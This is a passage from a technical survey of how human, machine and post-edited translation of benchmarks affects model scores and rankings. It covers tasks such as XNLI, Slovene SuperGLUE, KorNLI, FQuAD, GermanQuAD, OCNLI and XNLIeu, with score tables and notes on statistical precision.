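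That finding is less robust than it appears. The program picks whichever answer the model considers most probable, and the team ranked the models by a score that corrects for the length of the answers. They also give scores without this correction:

| Model | Human, corrected (%) | Machine, corrected (%) | Human, uncorrected (%) | Machine, uncorrected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poro 34B, base | 41.4 | 36.9 | 36.1 | 34.1 |
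| Poro 34B, chat | 39.7 | 39.1 | 37.6 | 37.4 |
| Ahma 3B, base | 32.4 | 30.7 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Ahma 3B, chat | 32.3 | 31.0 | 29.0 | 25.9 |

Without the correction, Poro's chat version leads on both translations, and Ahma's order reverses in the other direction. Ahma's corrected scores on the human translation differ by about one question. The two translations evidently affect base and chat models differently, but these results do not show which kind benefits from machine translation.

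Choenni, Rajaee and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation Practices in Multilingual NLP*, compared human translations with NLLB machine translations on four tasks, including XNLI and the story-ending task XStoryCloze. They tested XLM-R after training it in English and two instruction-following models, BLOOMz and AYA. The average difference in accuracy was 2.6%, and they concluded that machine translation is an acceptable alternative for classification tasks.

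The average hides much larger differences in both directions. On XNLI, XLM-R scored five points higher on the machine version in Hindi and four higher in Swahili, in line with the results of Agrawal and colleagues, but five points lower in Chinese. The Chinese result probably reflects poor translation, since Agrawal and colleagues had found NLLB's Chinese so weak that they replaced it with another system. On XStoryCloze, the machine version lowered AYA's score by up to eight points while XLM-R's hardly moved, and this was enough to change which model came first:

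| Language and version | XLM-R (%) | BLOOMz (%) | AYA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basque, human translation | 79 | 84 | 83 |
| Basque, machine translation | 79 | 78 | 75 |
| Russian, human translation | 84 | 73 | 90 |
| Russian, machine translation | 85 | 73 | 82 |

When the test items are translated by machine instead of by people, XLM-R moves from last to first in Basque and from second to first in Russian. Choenni and colleagues did not set out to rank these models, and XLM-R had an advantage because it was trained on the task. They support their conclusion with rank correlations of 0.77 to 0.99 between the two versions. Those correlations compare the order of languages for a single model, so they show that the same languages remain difficult, but not that the same model remains best.

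Translation benchmarks can show the same effect. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (2025) replaced the non-English sentences in Flores, a collection of sentences in many languages, with translations by a language model. Most of the translation systems tested then scored higher, and their ranking could reverse.

### The score gap as a quality check

Agrawal and colleagues suggest using the score gap to check human translations. A benchmark builder machine-translates the English items, runs a model on both the human and machine translations, and rechecks the human translation in any language where the machine version scores much higher. This costs little and doesn't require speakers of the language. It would have flagged Urdu, which has the largest XNLI gap with Google Translate in both their experiment and that of Upadhyay and Upadhya.

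The size of the gap depends on the machine translation system as well as the human translation. When Agrawal and colleagues used NLLB instead of Google Translate with the same human translations, the average gap fell from 3.7 points to 2.2, and Urdu's fell from 7.8 to 6.3. A language with poor machine translation could therefore pass the check even if its human translations are poor too, because errors in the two versions cancel out in the score. Literal machine translation could also produce a gap where the human version has no errors.

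The gap is therefore more useful for choosing which languages to inspect than for deciding which translation is right. Inspection can involve relabelling the items or marking translation errors. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues mark errors in machine-translated benchmarks in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*. For relabelling, the same native speakers should see both translations of the same items, without knowing which is which. Otherwise, differences between annotators or between samples can look like differences in translation quality.

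## Benchmarks for single languages that mix human and machine translation

A benchmark suite for one language combines several tasks and usually ranks models by their average score. If the builders can't afford human translators for everything, the share of human translation varies between tasks and between the training, development and test sets. Slovene SuperGLUE is a useful case because its builders published these shares and trained the same models on human and machine translations of the same items.

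### What Slovene SuperGLUE contains

The table gives the number of items that people translated for Žagar and Robnik-Šikonja, out of the English total. Google's software translated the rest.

| Task | What the model decides | Training | Development | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Yes or no to a question about a passage | 92 of 9,427 | 18 of 3,270 | 30 of 3,245 |
| CB | Whether a short text supports a statement | 250 of 250 | 56 of 56 | 250 of 250 |
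| COPA | Which of two causes or effects is more plausible | 400 of 400 | 100 of 100 | 500 of 500 |
| MultiRC | Which answers about a paragraph are right | 15 of 5,100 | 3 of 953 | 30 of 1,800 |
| RTE | Whether one text entails another | 232 of 2,500 | 29 of 278 | 29 of 300 |
| WSC | Whether a pronoun refers to a given name | 554 of 554 | 104 of 104 | 146 of 146 |

The Slovene version leaves out two of SuperGLUE's eight tasks. One is WiC, the word-sense task in which Slovene vocabulary reveals the answers. The other is ReCoRD, in which the model fills a gap in a sentence with a name from a news passage. Slovene names change their endings with grammatical case, so the form that fits the gap often doesn't occur in the passage. The translation software also mishandled the tags that mark the names, and the team found ReCoRD's test items confusing and ambiguous.

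The tags also ruled out a machine-translated WSC, so this task exists only in human translation. Translation still changed its difficulty. Ulčar, Žagar and colleagues (2021) write in *Evaluation of contextual embeddings on less-resourced languages*, an earlier account of the project, that the task is harder in Slovene because the verb alone can show who is meant. The 2022 paper adds that verb forms can also reveal the answer because they carry gender. SloBERTa, a model trained only on Slovene, scored 73.3% on the Slovene items. The English model BERT scored 64.3% on the originals, slightly less than always giving the most common answer would score.

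### Human and machine translations of the same training items

For the comparison, Žagar and Robnik-Šikonja used only the items that people had translated and made a second version of them with Google's software. They trained four models on each version, leaving out WSC. The table gives the average score over the five remaining tasks.

| Model | Languages | Human translation | Machine translation |
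|---|---|---|---|
| SloBERTa | Slovene | 57.2 | 55.8 |
| CroSloEngual BERT | Croatian, Slovene, English | 55.6 | 53.4 |
| Multilingual BERT | 104 languages | 54.3 | 55.2 |
| XLM-R | 100 languages | 53.5 | 50.1 |
| Average | | 55.1 | 53.6 |

The models score 1.5 points higher with human translation than with machine translation, and the second- and third-ranked models swap places. CroSloEngual BERT leads multilingual BERT by 1.3 points with human translation and trails it by 1.8 with machine translation. The authors conclude that human-translated data improves performance.

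The paper is unclear about whether the models trained on machine translations were tested on human-translated or machine-translated items. The suite's general rule is to test only on human translations, but the description of this experiment could also mean that both the training and test items were machine-translated. In that case, the comparison would not measure the effect of a mismatch between training and test data.

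The table breaks down the 1.5 points by task. Scores are averages over the four models, and the last column gives the score for always choosing the most common answer.

| Task | Human translation | Machine translation | Effect on the five-task average | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 63.3 | 63.3 | 0 | 63.3 |
| CB | 70.6 | 67.0 | +0.7 | 35.1 |
| COPA | 56.0 | 54.8 | +0.2 | 50.0 |
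| MultiRC | 29.1 | 31.7 | −0.5 | 38.5 |
| RTE | 56.7 | 51.0 | +1.1 | 58.6 |

RTE contributes most of the difference, but its 5.7 points amount to fewer than two of its 29 test items. On BoolQ, all eight runs score 63.3%, or 19 of 30, because every model always gives the more common answer. On MultiRC, where the models had 15 training examples, all eight runs score below the figure in the last column. Multilingual BERT's apparent improvement with machine translation comes almost entirely from MultiRC, where its score rises from 26.6 to 33.6.

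### How much a small test set can show

The standard error describes how far a score would typically move if the builders had drawn different test items of the same kind. For accuracy p on n items, it is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.55 and n = 29, the standard error is 0.092, or about 9 points. A model that scores 55% on RTE could plausibly have a true accuracy from 37% to 73%. The standard error is 2.2 points for COPA's 500 items and 0.7 for the 5,010 items of an XNLI test set. Some of the RTE scores, such as 57.2%, are impossible for a single run on 29 items, so they are probably averages over several runs. Averaging reduces the effect of chance in training, but not the error that comes from testing on only 29 items.

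The average over tasks hides the problem because it gives a task with 29 items the same weight as one with 500. The error in RTE alone adds about 1.8 points of uncertainty to each model's five-task average, more than the 1.3 points that separate second from third place with human translation. Two models tested on the same items share some of this error, so the error in the difference between their scores may be smaller, but the paper doesn't report how often their answers differed. BoolQ adds the same 12.7 points to every model's average in this comparison, although none of the models has learned the task.

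CB and COPA have larger test sets, and the models learned something from at least one of them. For these two tasks, the team also tried a second translation program, DeepL. Averaging the published scores gives:

| Model | Human translation | Google | DeepL |
|---|---|---|---|
| SloBERTa | 68.6 | 65.0 | 65.3 |
| CroSloEngual BERT | 62.7 | 59.6 | 62.2 |
| Multilingual BERT | 62.2 | 60.7 | 58.2 |
| XLM-R | 59.9 | 58.3 | 53.8 |

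Every model scores highest with human translation, which modestly supports the paper's conclusion. SloBERTa comes first in every column, by at least three points. The swap between second and third place occurs with Google but not with DeepL, so machine translation in general can't be the cause. Žagar and Robnik-Šikonja call the differences between the two programs surprisingly large and can't explain them. For example, XLM-R's average of accuracy and F1 on CB is 11 points lower with DeepL than with Google.

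The suite's main results have the same weakness. For these results, the models trained on all the data, which was mostly machine-translated in the large tasks, and were tested only on human-translated items. XLM-R finished 0.9 points ahead of CroSloEngual BERT, but it would have finished behind without its three extra correct answers on BoolQ (23 versus 20), which added 1.7 points to its six-task average.

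*Generative Model for Less-Resourced Language with 1 billion parameters* (2024) describes later tests on the suite in which models see a few solved examples in the prompt instead of training on the task. This removes most of the mismatch between training and test text, but a test on the same 29 or 30 items would be just as imprecise.

### Choosing a model on machine-translated data

A mismatch can also affect a score through the development set, which developers use to choose among saved versions of a model, called checkpoints. If the development set is machine-translated and the test set is human-translated, the selection favours checkpoints that fit machine translation.

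| Checkpoint | Machine-translated development set (%) | Human-translated test set (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, early | 78 | 76 |
| Model A, late | 81 | 74 |
| Model B, early | 77 | 74 |
| Model B, late | 79 | 75 |

The developer keeps each model's late checkpoint, and model B beats model A by 75 to 74. With a human-translated development set that agreed with the test set, the developer would have kept model A's early checkpoint, and A would have won by 76 to 75.

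Ebing and Glavaš (2023), in *To Translate or Not to Translate*, measured the effect for languages with little training text. They trained XLM-R on machine-translated data and chose checkpoints by their score on English development data, on a machine translation of that data, or on real data in the test language. The table gives the test scores for each method, averaged over four ways of combining the training data.

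| Task | English | Machine translation | Real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmericasNLI, inference (accuracy) | 62.6 | 62.8 | 62.9 |
| NusaX, sentiment (F1) | 79.3 | 79.6 | 80.2 |
| MasakhaNER 2.0, names (F1) | 60.1 | 60.3 | 62.2 |
| Average | 67.3 | 67.6 | 68.4 |

Choosing a model on machine-translated development data instead of real data lowers scores by 0.1 to 1.9 points. Two of the three losses are about as small as the variation between runs. The third may have other causes, since the English data consists of separate news texts and the name labels had to be projected onto the translations. Ebing and Glavaš recommend machine-translated development data where no real data exists, because it worked slightly better than English data in this experiment.

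These losses come only from deciding when to stop training. Developers also use the development set to choose learning rates and other settings, which gives them more chances to fit its peculiarities. In *Model Selection for Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Chen and Ritter (2020) report that when they used English data to choose among models trained with different settings, the choice was often poor for other languages. They did not test machine-translated development sets.

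For a task like BoolQ in Slovene, machine-translated development data is probably still the better choice. Only 18 of the development items have human translations, so a single answer changes the score by 5.6 points, and that much noise does more harm than a bias of one or two points from machine translation.

A Greek benchmark shows how the choice of translation can change which model looks best. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) compared a base model with three versions they had trained to reason in Greek. They tested the models on school mathematics problems, 250 translated by people and 1,095 by a language model.

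| Model | Human-translated items (%) | Machine-translated items (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 95.6 | 90.7 |
| Trained on part of the reasoning data | 94.0 | 95.1 |
| Trained on all the reasoning data | 93.6 | 95.3 |
| Trained on reasoning data, then on general data too | 87.6 | 90.4 |

The base model ranks first on the human translations and third on the machine translations. The paper attributes this to the training data of the trained versions. The language model that translated the problems also wrote the Greek solutions in the mathematics part of that data, so the trained versions, unlike the base model, had been trained on text in its style. A search for test items copied into the training data would not detect this advantage, because only the style is shared.

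On the human translations, the base model leads the version trained on all the reasoning data by only five answers, which could be chance. The scores in the two columns also come from different problems. But harder problems would have lowered all four scores, and while the base model's score fell by 4.9 points, the other three rose.

To measure how much chance affects training, the same team trained one configuration three times, changing only the random seed, which sets the order of the examples and some starting values. On a mixed Greek test of 1,000 items, it scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. They calculate that, with this much variation, reliably detecting a true difference of 3.2 points would take about 40 training runs of each version. The estimate depends heavily on the one low score, but it is a reason to distrust rankings based on differences of one or two points.

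### Post-edited test sets in Korean

KorNLI reduces the mismatch by using post-edited machine translation for its development and test sets. Its companion KorSTS, which covers rating the similarity of two sentences from 0 to 5, uses the same method. It has 5,749 machine-translated training pairs, 1,500 post-edited development pairs and 1,379 post-edited test pairs.

Ham and colleagues hired two translators with at least seven years of experience, who each corrected half the data and checked the other's work. They left 47% of the sentences unchanged in KorNLI and 53% in KorSTS. The BLEU score between the machine translation and the corrected text was 63.3 for KorNLI and 73.3 for KorSTS, compared with 49.3 for XNLI's French system against a human reference. The development and test sets went through the same process, so these datasets largely avoid the selection problem.

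The disadvantage of post-editing is that the test set keeps many features of machine translation. *Post-editese* measured variety of vocabulary by dividing the number of distinct words in a text by the total number of words. Compared with human translation from scratch, the ratio was 1.2% to 4.8% lower in post-edited text and 2.9% to 10.9% lower in raw machine translation. Post-edited text fell between the other two in all six comparisons, probably because a draft influences the person who corrects it.

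None of the texts was Korean, and in one dataset the people translating from scratch were not necessarily professionals. Readers may not notice the difference, since an earlier study that the paper reviews found that neither translation students nor a computer program could recognise post-edited text. But a model can respond to small statistical differences that readers miss, and *Do LLMs Truly Benefit from Longer Context in Automatic Post-Editing?* (2026) describes post-editese as a persistent concern.

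If a post-edited test favours models trained on machine translation, those models should gain more than usual on KorNLI. The larger XLM-R scored 80.3% after training in English and 83.4% after training on machine-translated Korean. This gain of 3.1 points is close to the 3.5 that Borchert and colleagues found for XLM-R on XNLI, where people translated the test items from scratch. These results show no sign of a large advantage, but the two benchmarks differ in languages and translation software. A direct comparison would need a second Korean version of the same items, translated without a machine draft.

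The translators also did not see the English labels, which Ham and colleagues say saved time. So they had no direct way to notice when a correct translation made a label wrong. In some KorSTS pairs scored above 4, the two sentences became identical in Korean, which should mean a score of 5. Ham and colleagues describe such errors as few but did not count them.

The KorNLI and KorSTS paper argues that the labels remain meaningful because training on KorNLI before KorSTS improved the KorSTS results. For two versions of XLM-R, the correlation with the reference scores, multiplied by 100, rose by 4 and 11 points. This makes it unlikely that most labels are wrong, but it doesn't rule out a moderate number of errors. Some of the gain could also come from the models' familiarity with the style of the translation software, since the same software translated both datasets.

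### Dutch, Finnish and newer Slovene suites

Some suites combine translated tasks with tasks that use text written in the language. *DUMB* (de Vries, Wieling and Nissim, 2023) has nine Dutch tasks, six from Dutch sources such as book reviews, tweets and news, and three translated from English. The team corrected every item in its machine translation of COPA, and SICK-NL is an existing Dutch translation of an inference dataset. For SQuAD, eight students corrected the machine-translated test set, but the training and development sets are uncorrected machine translation. The team chose learning rates and other settings on the development data, so its question-answering scores are open to the selection problem.

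DUMB does not average raw scores. It uses relative error reduction (RER), the share of a baseline model's errors that another model avoids:

RER = (model's score − baseline score) / (100 − baseline score)

If the baseline scores 80% and another model 85%, the RER is 5/20, or 25%. The baseline is BERTje, the first Dutch BERT model. The team trained each model five times and tested whether differences were statistically significant. The Slovene comparison lacks significance tests.

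An English model, the large version of DeBERTaV3, came first. Averaging the published results separately for the two kinds of task gives a different order (RER in %):

| Model | Pre-training languages | All nine tasks | Six tasks from Dutch sources | Three translated tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTaV3 large | English | 15.7 | 5.5 | 36.0 |
| XLM-R large | 100 languages | 14.4 | 15.7 | 11.9 |
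| mDeBERTaV3 base | Many languages | 12.8 | 6.9 | 24.7 |
| RobBERT-2022 | Dutch | 3.6 | 6.6 | −2.4 |

The English model, DeBERTaV3, ranks first because of its scores on the translated tasks. On the tasks from Dutch sources, it falls slightly behind the much smaller Dutch model RobBERT-2022 and far behind XLM-R. Translation may not be the reason, because the translated tasks test reasoning and reading, at which DeBERTaV3 is also strong in English, while several of the others involve labelling words. XLM-R's low average on the translated tasks comes from COPA, where it scored 52.2%, close to guessing, after training on only 400 items. Still, someone choosing a model for Dutch text should look at the scores for the two groups of tasks separately.

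In *FIN-bench-v2*, Kytöniemi, Piha and colleagues (2025) assembled a Finnish suite for language models from human-translated, machine-translated and hand-corrected tasks. To decide which tasks to keep, they trained small models on different text collections and checked whether scores rose steadily and ranked the models consistently. The model trained only on text machine-translated from English consistently beat those trained on human-written text. The authors suspect that it benefited from features its training text shared with the tasks, most of which are translations. If so, adding more translated tasks to the average would reinforce the advantage.

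Slovenian-LLM-Eval, a newer Slovene suite, consists of machine-translated English benchmarks. Native speakers corrected some of these benchmarks, and *Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language* (2026) reports that models specialised in Slovene beat nearly all the open multilingual models on the corrected ones. Faulty Slovene may hide this advantage on the uncorrected benchmarks, but the two groups of benchmarks also test different skills.

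Correction can also repair faults in the English items, as it did for 89 items in the *Estonian WinoGrande Dataset*. On these items, four large models averaged 73.0% in the repaired Estonian version, 56.5% in the English originals and 44.9% in machine translations of those originals. Across all 1,767 items, these 89 add about 1.4 points to the human translation's lead over the machine translation. Comparing corrected and uncorrected versions of the same tasks, and counting such repairs separately, would show how much of the specialised models' lead comes from better Slovene.

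## What native test sets reveal

A benchmark made only of translations cannot show whether translated training data is good enough for text originally written in the target language, because style mismatch affects its scores. Testing one model on a native dataset is not enough either. If accuracy falls from 80% on translated items to 70% on native ones, the native questions may simply be harder.

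A more informative design trains the same model once on native data and once on translated data, then tests both versions on native and on translated items. A harder test lowers both scores, so the difference between the two versions is what matters. If F(a, b) is the score after training on data a and testing on data b, then

lead(b) = F(translated, b) − F(native, b)

swing = lead(translated test) − lead(native test)

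When one training set gives better results than another on translated items but worse results on native ones, translated text is not necessarily the cause. Native and translated datasets usually also differ in their topics, question writers and rules for marking answers.

### A reversal in French

Siblini, Pasqual and colleagues (2019), in *Multilingual Question Answering applied to Conversational Agents*, made this comparison with multilingual BERT. Their native data came from *FQuAD* (d'Hoffschmidt, Belblidia and colleagues, 2020), which contains questions that French university students wrote about French Wikipedia articles. Version 1.0 has about 20,700 training questions, and its 3,188 development questions served as the native test.

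The translated test set was the first paragraph of each of 48 articles in SQuAD's English evaluation data, translated by humans. The team trained on English SQuAD, alone or with a French version produced by Google's translation software. The table gives F1 / EM.

| Training data | Human-translated SQuAD sample | Native FQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| English SQuAD (zero-shot) | 76.65 / 61.77 | 71.43 / 47.65 |
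| Native French | 77.11 / 61.16 | 74.75 / 49.87 |
| English SQuAD and its machine translation | 82.39 / 66.36 | 73.90 / 46.42 |
| All three | 83.41 / 66.36 | 76.71 / 51.63 |

Models trained on English plus machine-translated data score 5.28 F1 points higher than models trained on native French data on the translated sample, but 0.85 points lower on FQuAD.

The zero-shot results help to divide this swing into two parts. The table gives differences in F1.

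| Comparison | Translated sample | Native FQuAD | Swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only, minus native French | −0.46 | −3.32 | 2.86 |
| English and machine translation, minus native French | +5.28 | −0.85 | 6.13 |
| Effect of adding the machine translation | +5.74 | +2.47 | 3.27 |

The English-only model never trained on translated text, so translated training data cannot explain the 2.86 points. The most likely cause is that the English training data and the translated sample both come from SQuAD, so they share a question style and conventions for marking answers. The translated test passages may also stay closer to English wording than FQuAD's passages do.

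The other 3.27 points appear only when the team adds machine-translated data. They include any benefit from matching translated text with translated text, but the French version of SQuAD also gives the model more practice with SQuAD's conventions, so the figure probably overstates the effect of the match.

Adding machine-translated data raised F1 on FQuAD by 2.47 points but lowered exact match by 1.23. Loose answer boundaries in the translated data could explain at most part of that drop, because exact match rose by 4.59 points on the translated sample.

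The test sample is also small. It probably has 327 questions, since all its published exact-match scores are multiples of 1/327, and the standard error of such a score is about 2.6 points. The lead of 5.20 points in exact match is 17 questions. The total swing is probably real, but its division into 2.86 and 3.27 is imprecise. On FQuAD, a lead of 0.85 F1 points between single results could be chance, although the native model's lead of 3.45 points in exact match is more convincing. The English and machine-translated training data together also contain several times as many questions as FQuAD.

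### Native and translated training on FQuAD

D'Hoffschmidt and colleagues ran the native half of the comparison on a larger scale with FQuAD, whose version 1.1 has 50,741 training questions and 5,668 development questions. They machine-translated SQuAD into French and discarded every item whose translated answer did not line up with the translated passage, which left about 40,700 items. They then trained CamemBERT, a French-only model, on each set and tested it on the FQuAD development questions.

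| Model | Training data | F1 | EM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CamemBERT base | Native French | 88.1 | 78.1 |
| CamemBERT base | Machine-translated SQuAD | 81.8 | 67.8 |
| CamemBERT large | Native French | 91.8 | 82.4 |
| CamemBERT large | Machine-translated SQuAD | 87.5 | 73.9 |
| XLM-R base | Native French | 85.5 | 74.9 |
| XLM-R base | English SQuAD (zero-shot) | 81.4 | 68.4 |

CamemBERT base scores 6.3 points higher in F1 and 10.3 points higher in exact match (EM) when trained on native questions rather than translated ones. The amount of training data does not explain the gap, because the model reached 85.5 F1 and 74.1 EM with only about 20,700 native questions from version 1.0, well above its scores with twice as many translated questions.

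The team attributes the gap to inaccurate translation, which would lower exact match more than F1. Answer length may also contribute. Excluding articles and punctuation, answers average 4.24 words in FQuAD and 2.72 in SQuAD, so a model trained on SQuAD may learn to end its answers too early. Discarding items whose answers could not be matched after translation probably made this worse, since short answers are easier to match, as the Spanish data showed.

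The XLM-R results support this second explanation. English SQuAD contains no translation errors, yet XLM-R trained on it trails the native-trained model on FQuAD by 4.1 points in F1 and 6.5 in exact match. XLM-R trained on FQuAD also trails the English-trained model on English SQuAD, by 5.1 and 7.4 points. The change of language accounts for some of these gaps, but each dataset clearly favors models trained on its own kind of questions, even without translation.

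Exact-match scores from different French papers are not comparable. For multilingual BERT trained on FQuAD 1.0, Siblini and colleagues measured 49.9%, Cattan and colleagues measured 61.8% with default settings, and the FQuAD team measured 71.8%. The FQuAD team tested on the larger development set, accepted any of three reference answers per question and ignored French articles such as "le" and "la", all of which can change the score.

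### A larger reversal in German

The German results show more directly how answer conventions can reverse a ranking. Möller, Risch and Pietsch (2021), in *GermanQuAD and GermanDPR*, collected 11,518 native training questions and 2,204 test questions with up to three reference answers each. They trained GELECTRA, a German-only model, on the machine-translated SQuAD released by Lewis and colleagues, then trained a second version further on the native questions. They tested both versions on native GermanQuAD and on XQuAD's professionally translated German items.

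Besides F1, the team reports top-1 accuracy, the share of questions for which the model's answer overlaps the reference at all. The table lists each result as F1 / top-1 accuracy.

| Model | Training data | Native GermanQuAD | Translated XQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GELECTRA base | Machine-translated | 65.9 / 77.7 | 75.5 / 82.9 |
| GELECTRA base | Machine-translated, then native | 78.2 / 86.8 | 70.9 / 85.0 |
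| GELECTRA large | Machine-translated | 78.8 / 88.7 | 81.1 / 89.2 |
| GELECTRA large | Machine-translated, then native | 88.1 / 93.7 | 73.4 / 90.7 |

Native training raises the base model's F1 by 12.3 points on GermanQuAD and lowers it by 4.6 on XQuAD, a difference of 16.9 points. For the large model, the difference is 17.0 points, nearly three times the French figure. Unlike F1, top-1 accuracy rises with native training on both tests.

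On XQuAD, the natively trained models overlap the right answer slightly more often but lose points when their answers start or end in a different place from the reference. GermanQuAD's annotators often marked longer answers, some of them several sentences long. Where the reference in a translated item is "Maxim Gorki", the native model may answer "on board the Soviet cruise ship SS Maxim Gorki". Möller and colleagues checked the mismatches by hand and often found the longer answers as valid as the references, or better.

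Top-1 accuracy favors longer answers, because they are more likely to overlap the reference. Even so, the base model improves much less on the translated test (2.1 points) than on the native one (9.1). Matching the training data to the test still gives some advantage, but F1 greatly exaggerates it. A reader who sees such a reversal in question answering should compare answer lengths in the datasets before attributing it to translationese.

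### Chinese inference data

Inference tasks have no answer boundaries to distort the comparison. For *OCNLI* (2020), Hu, Richardson and colleagues collected about 56,000 sentence pairs. They took premises from Chinese government reports, news, novels, a talk show and telephone conversations, and 145 language students wrote the hypotheses. The team trained a Chinese RoBERTa model on these pairs, on XNLI's machine-translated training set, and on the two combined. The table gives accuracy (%) on OCNLI's native test set and on the CLUE diagnostics, 514 problems from a separate group of Chinese linguists.

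| Training data | Pairs | OCNLI test | CLUE diagnostics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native | 50,000 | 78.2 | 61.3 |
| Machine-translated | 392,000 | 70.4 | 62.5 |
| Both | 443,000 | 75.6 | 63.7 |

Training on native data gives a score 7.8 points higher on OCNLI than training on translated data, with about an eighth as many examples. A second machine translation of the same English data gave similar results, so the gap is not due to one poor translation system. *Investigating Transfer Learning in Multilingual Pre-trained Language Models* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) later compared native and translated training sets of the same size. On OCNLI's development set, RoBERTa scored 79.1% when trained on 50,000 native pairs and 67.4% when trained on 50,000 translated ones.

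On the CLUE diagnostics, however, models trained on native data lose their lead. The same people wrote OCNLI's training and test pairs, and models can learn those writers' habits. For example, "at least" often appears in entailed hypotheses and "any" in contradictions. RoBERTa trained on the native data scored 65.0% on the test set without the premises, while always choosing the most common label would score 38.1%.

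Many premises occur in both the training and test sets. Removing these premises from training lowered scores by 1.5 to 2.5 points, but it also shrank the training set by about 40%.

The 7.8-point lead therefore overstates how much native data improves Chinese inference in general. Native data does seem to be more useful per example, since training on about 25,000 native pairs was enough to match training on the full translated set on the CLUE diagnostics.

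The Chinese comparison has no translated test set, so it cannot show a reversal. The OCNLI team decided against using XNLI's human-translated Chinese items after five annotators relabelled 200 of them. The majority label matched XNLI's for only 67% of them, compared with 84% for 200 OCNLI pairs labelled by the same group. The 67% figure is close to the 66.5% that Agrawal and colleagues found for human-translated Hindi, which suggests that XNLI's label problems extend to a language with plenty of training text.

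The 2021 follow-up also compares transfer methods by training XLM-R on MultiNLI in the original English and in machine-translated Chinese, so the two training sets have the same content. The table gives accuracy (%) on several Chinese tests.

| Test | Machine-translated Chinese | Original English (zero-shot) | Native Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCNLI development set | 72.6 | 72.0 | 79.2 |
| Linguists' diagnostic pairs | 60.9 | 70.2 | 68.0 |
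| Antonyms | 55.5 | 65.8 | 71.3 |
| Numerical reasoning | 46.8 | 50.9 | 65.5 |
| Same words, different meaning | 57.7 | 66.7 | 61.8 |

Translate-train beats zero-shot transfer by only 0.6 points on OCNLI, far less than it usually does on XNLI, and trails it by 4 to 10 points on the other tests. The losses on antonyms and numbers match those in the English stress tests of Artetxe and colleagues.

The last row is harder to reconcile with the earlier results, in which translated training text made models rely less on shared words, but the tests differ. The English test added an irrelevant statement to a sentence. On the nearest Chinese equivalent, models trained on translated data also did slightly better, by 0.7 to 2.1 points. The last row uses hypotheses made from the premise's own words, such as "The bank clerk left us in the cinema" for "We left the bank clerk in the cinema".

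XLM-R's low score on the diagnostic pairs may be specific to that model, since the Chinese RoBERTa scored about the same with translated data (67.7%) as with native data (67.8%).

### Three versions of a Basque test

The Basque dataset XNLIeu separates the effects of post-editing from those of native writing. Heredia and colleagues machine-translated XNLI's English items and had professionals correct the translations, keeping both versions. They also built a native test set of 621 pairs by taking 207 premises from recent Basque news and asking Basque speakers to write one hypothesis per label for each. The experiment compares training on MultiNLI's original English with training on its machine translation into Basque, and has no native Basque training set.

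The table gives accuracy (%) with zero-shot transfer, then with translate-train.

| Model | Machine-translated test | Post-edited test | Native test |
|---|---|---|---|
| IXAmBERT | 67.3 → 71.3 | 72.5 → 75.9 | 64.0 → 65.6 |
| Multilingual BERT | 57.9 → 71.3 | 60.1 → 74.8 | 52.4 → 62.8 |
| XLM-R large | 75.4 → 79.9 | 81.1 → 83.8 | 73.8 → 76.4 |
| Average gain | 7.3 | 6.9 | 4.9 |

Translate-train does best in every comparison, so the ranking of the methods does not reverse as it did for training data in French. Its average gain is smaller on native items, which is consistent with a mismatch between translated training text and native test text, but for XLM-R large the gain is almost the same on native items (2.6 points) as on post-edited ones (2.7). With 621 test items, the evidence that the gain differs between the two tests is weak.

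The order changes more clearly in another experiment with the same tests. The team trained the smaller XLM-R on MultiNLI in English and in machine translations into 14 languages, none of them Basque. This setup extends the Finnish control from the retraining experiments.

| Test | Original English (%) | Average of 14 translations (%) | Rank of English among 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-translated | 69.0 | 69.8 | 13th |
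| Post-edited | 73.4 | 72.7 | 7th |
| Native | 65.3 | 62.6 | 1st |

Training on original English rises from near the bottom of the ranking to the top as the test moves away from machine translation. A researcher who chose a training language using the machine-translated test would have picked Arabic, which ranks second to last on the native test. The pattern fits a mismatch between training and test text well, since the model, the number of examples and their content stay the same.

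English's lead over Spanish means little because it is only 0.3 points, or about two items. Heredia and colleagues explain the native results by loanwords and closeness between languages, which could account for Spanish's strong result. That explanation fits English less well, since English is not a neighbour of Basque, though the model was pre-trained on far more English text.

The native items also differ from XNLI in ways unrelated to translation. Their writers were told to avoid common shortcuts, such as using negation for contradictions. The word *ez* ("no") makes up 1.61% of the words in contradictory hypotheses in the post-edited test and 0.45% in the native one. This probably explains part of XLM-R large's drop of about 7 points from the post-edited test to the native one. Three language models that were prompted without training on MultiNLI scored about the same on both tests, although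 none exceeded 54%.

Post-editing the machine-translated test set raised the score of every fine-tuned model. In one uncorrected item, "No, I live off campus" had become "I don't live off campus" in Basque, which changes the label. Errors like this probably explain why the uncorrected version was harder, even though machine-translated tests were easier than human-translated ones for several XNLI languages.

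### Adding translated data to native data

Translated data may still be a useful supplement to native data, even when it gives worse results on its own. In the French experiment with multilingual BERT, training on native, English and machine-translated data together gave 76.71 F1 on FQuAD, 1.96 points above native data alone. Whether other models benefit in the same way seems to depend on their size and strength.

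Cattan and colleagues added about 90,000 machine-translated questions to FQuAD's native training data. They tested on FQuAD and on PIAF, a native French dataset from another project, which helps check whether a model has only learned the habits of FQuAD's annotators. The table gives F1 with native data alone, after tuning of the training settings, and then with translated data added.

| Model | FQuAD | PIAF |
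|---|---|---|
| FrALBERT base, 12 million parameters | 75.6 → 84.3 | 62.1 → 66.9 |
| CamemBERT base, 110 million | 85.5 → 86.7 | 63.8 → 64.3 |
| CamemBERT large, 335 million | 90.2 → 89.9 | 71.0 → 68.9 |
| XLM-R large, 559 million | 89.5 → 87.3 | 73.2 → 72.6 |

The smallest model gains up to 8.7 points, while the two largest lose a little on both tests. With the extra data, FrALBERT also overtakes CamemBERT base on PIAF. The FQuAD team found the same pattern on a smaller scale, where CamemBERT base gained 0.2 F1 points and the large version lost 0.6. Strong models may already have learned most of what they could from the translated questions, so the errors and different answer conventions in the translated data matter more.

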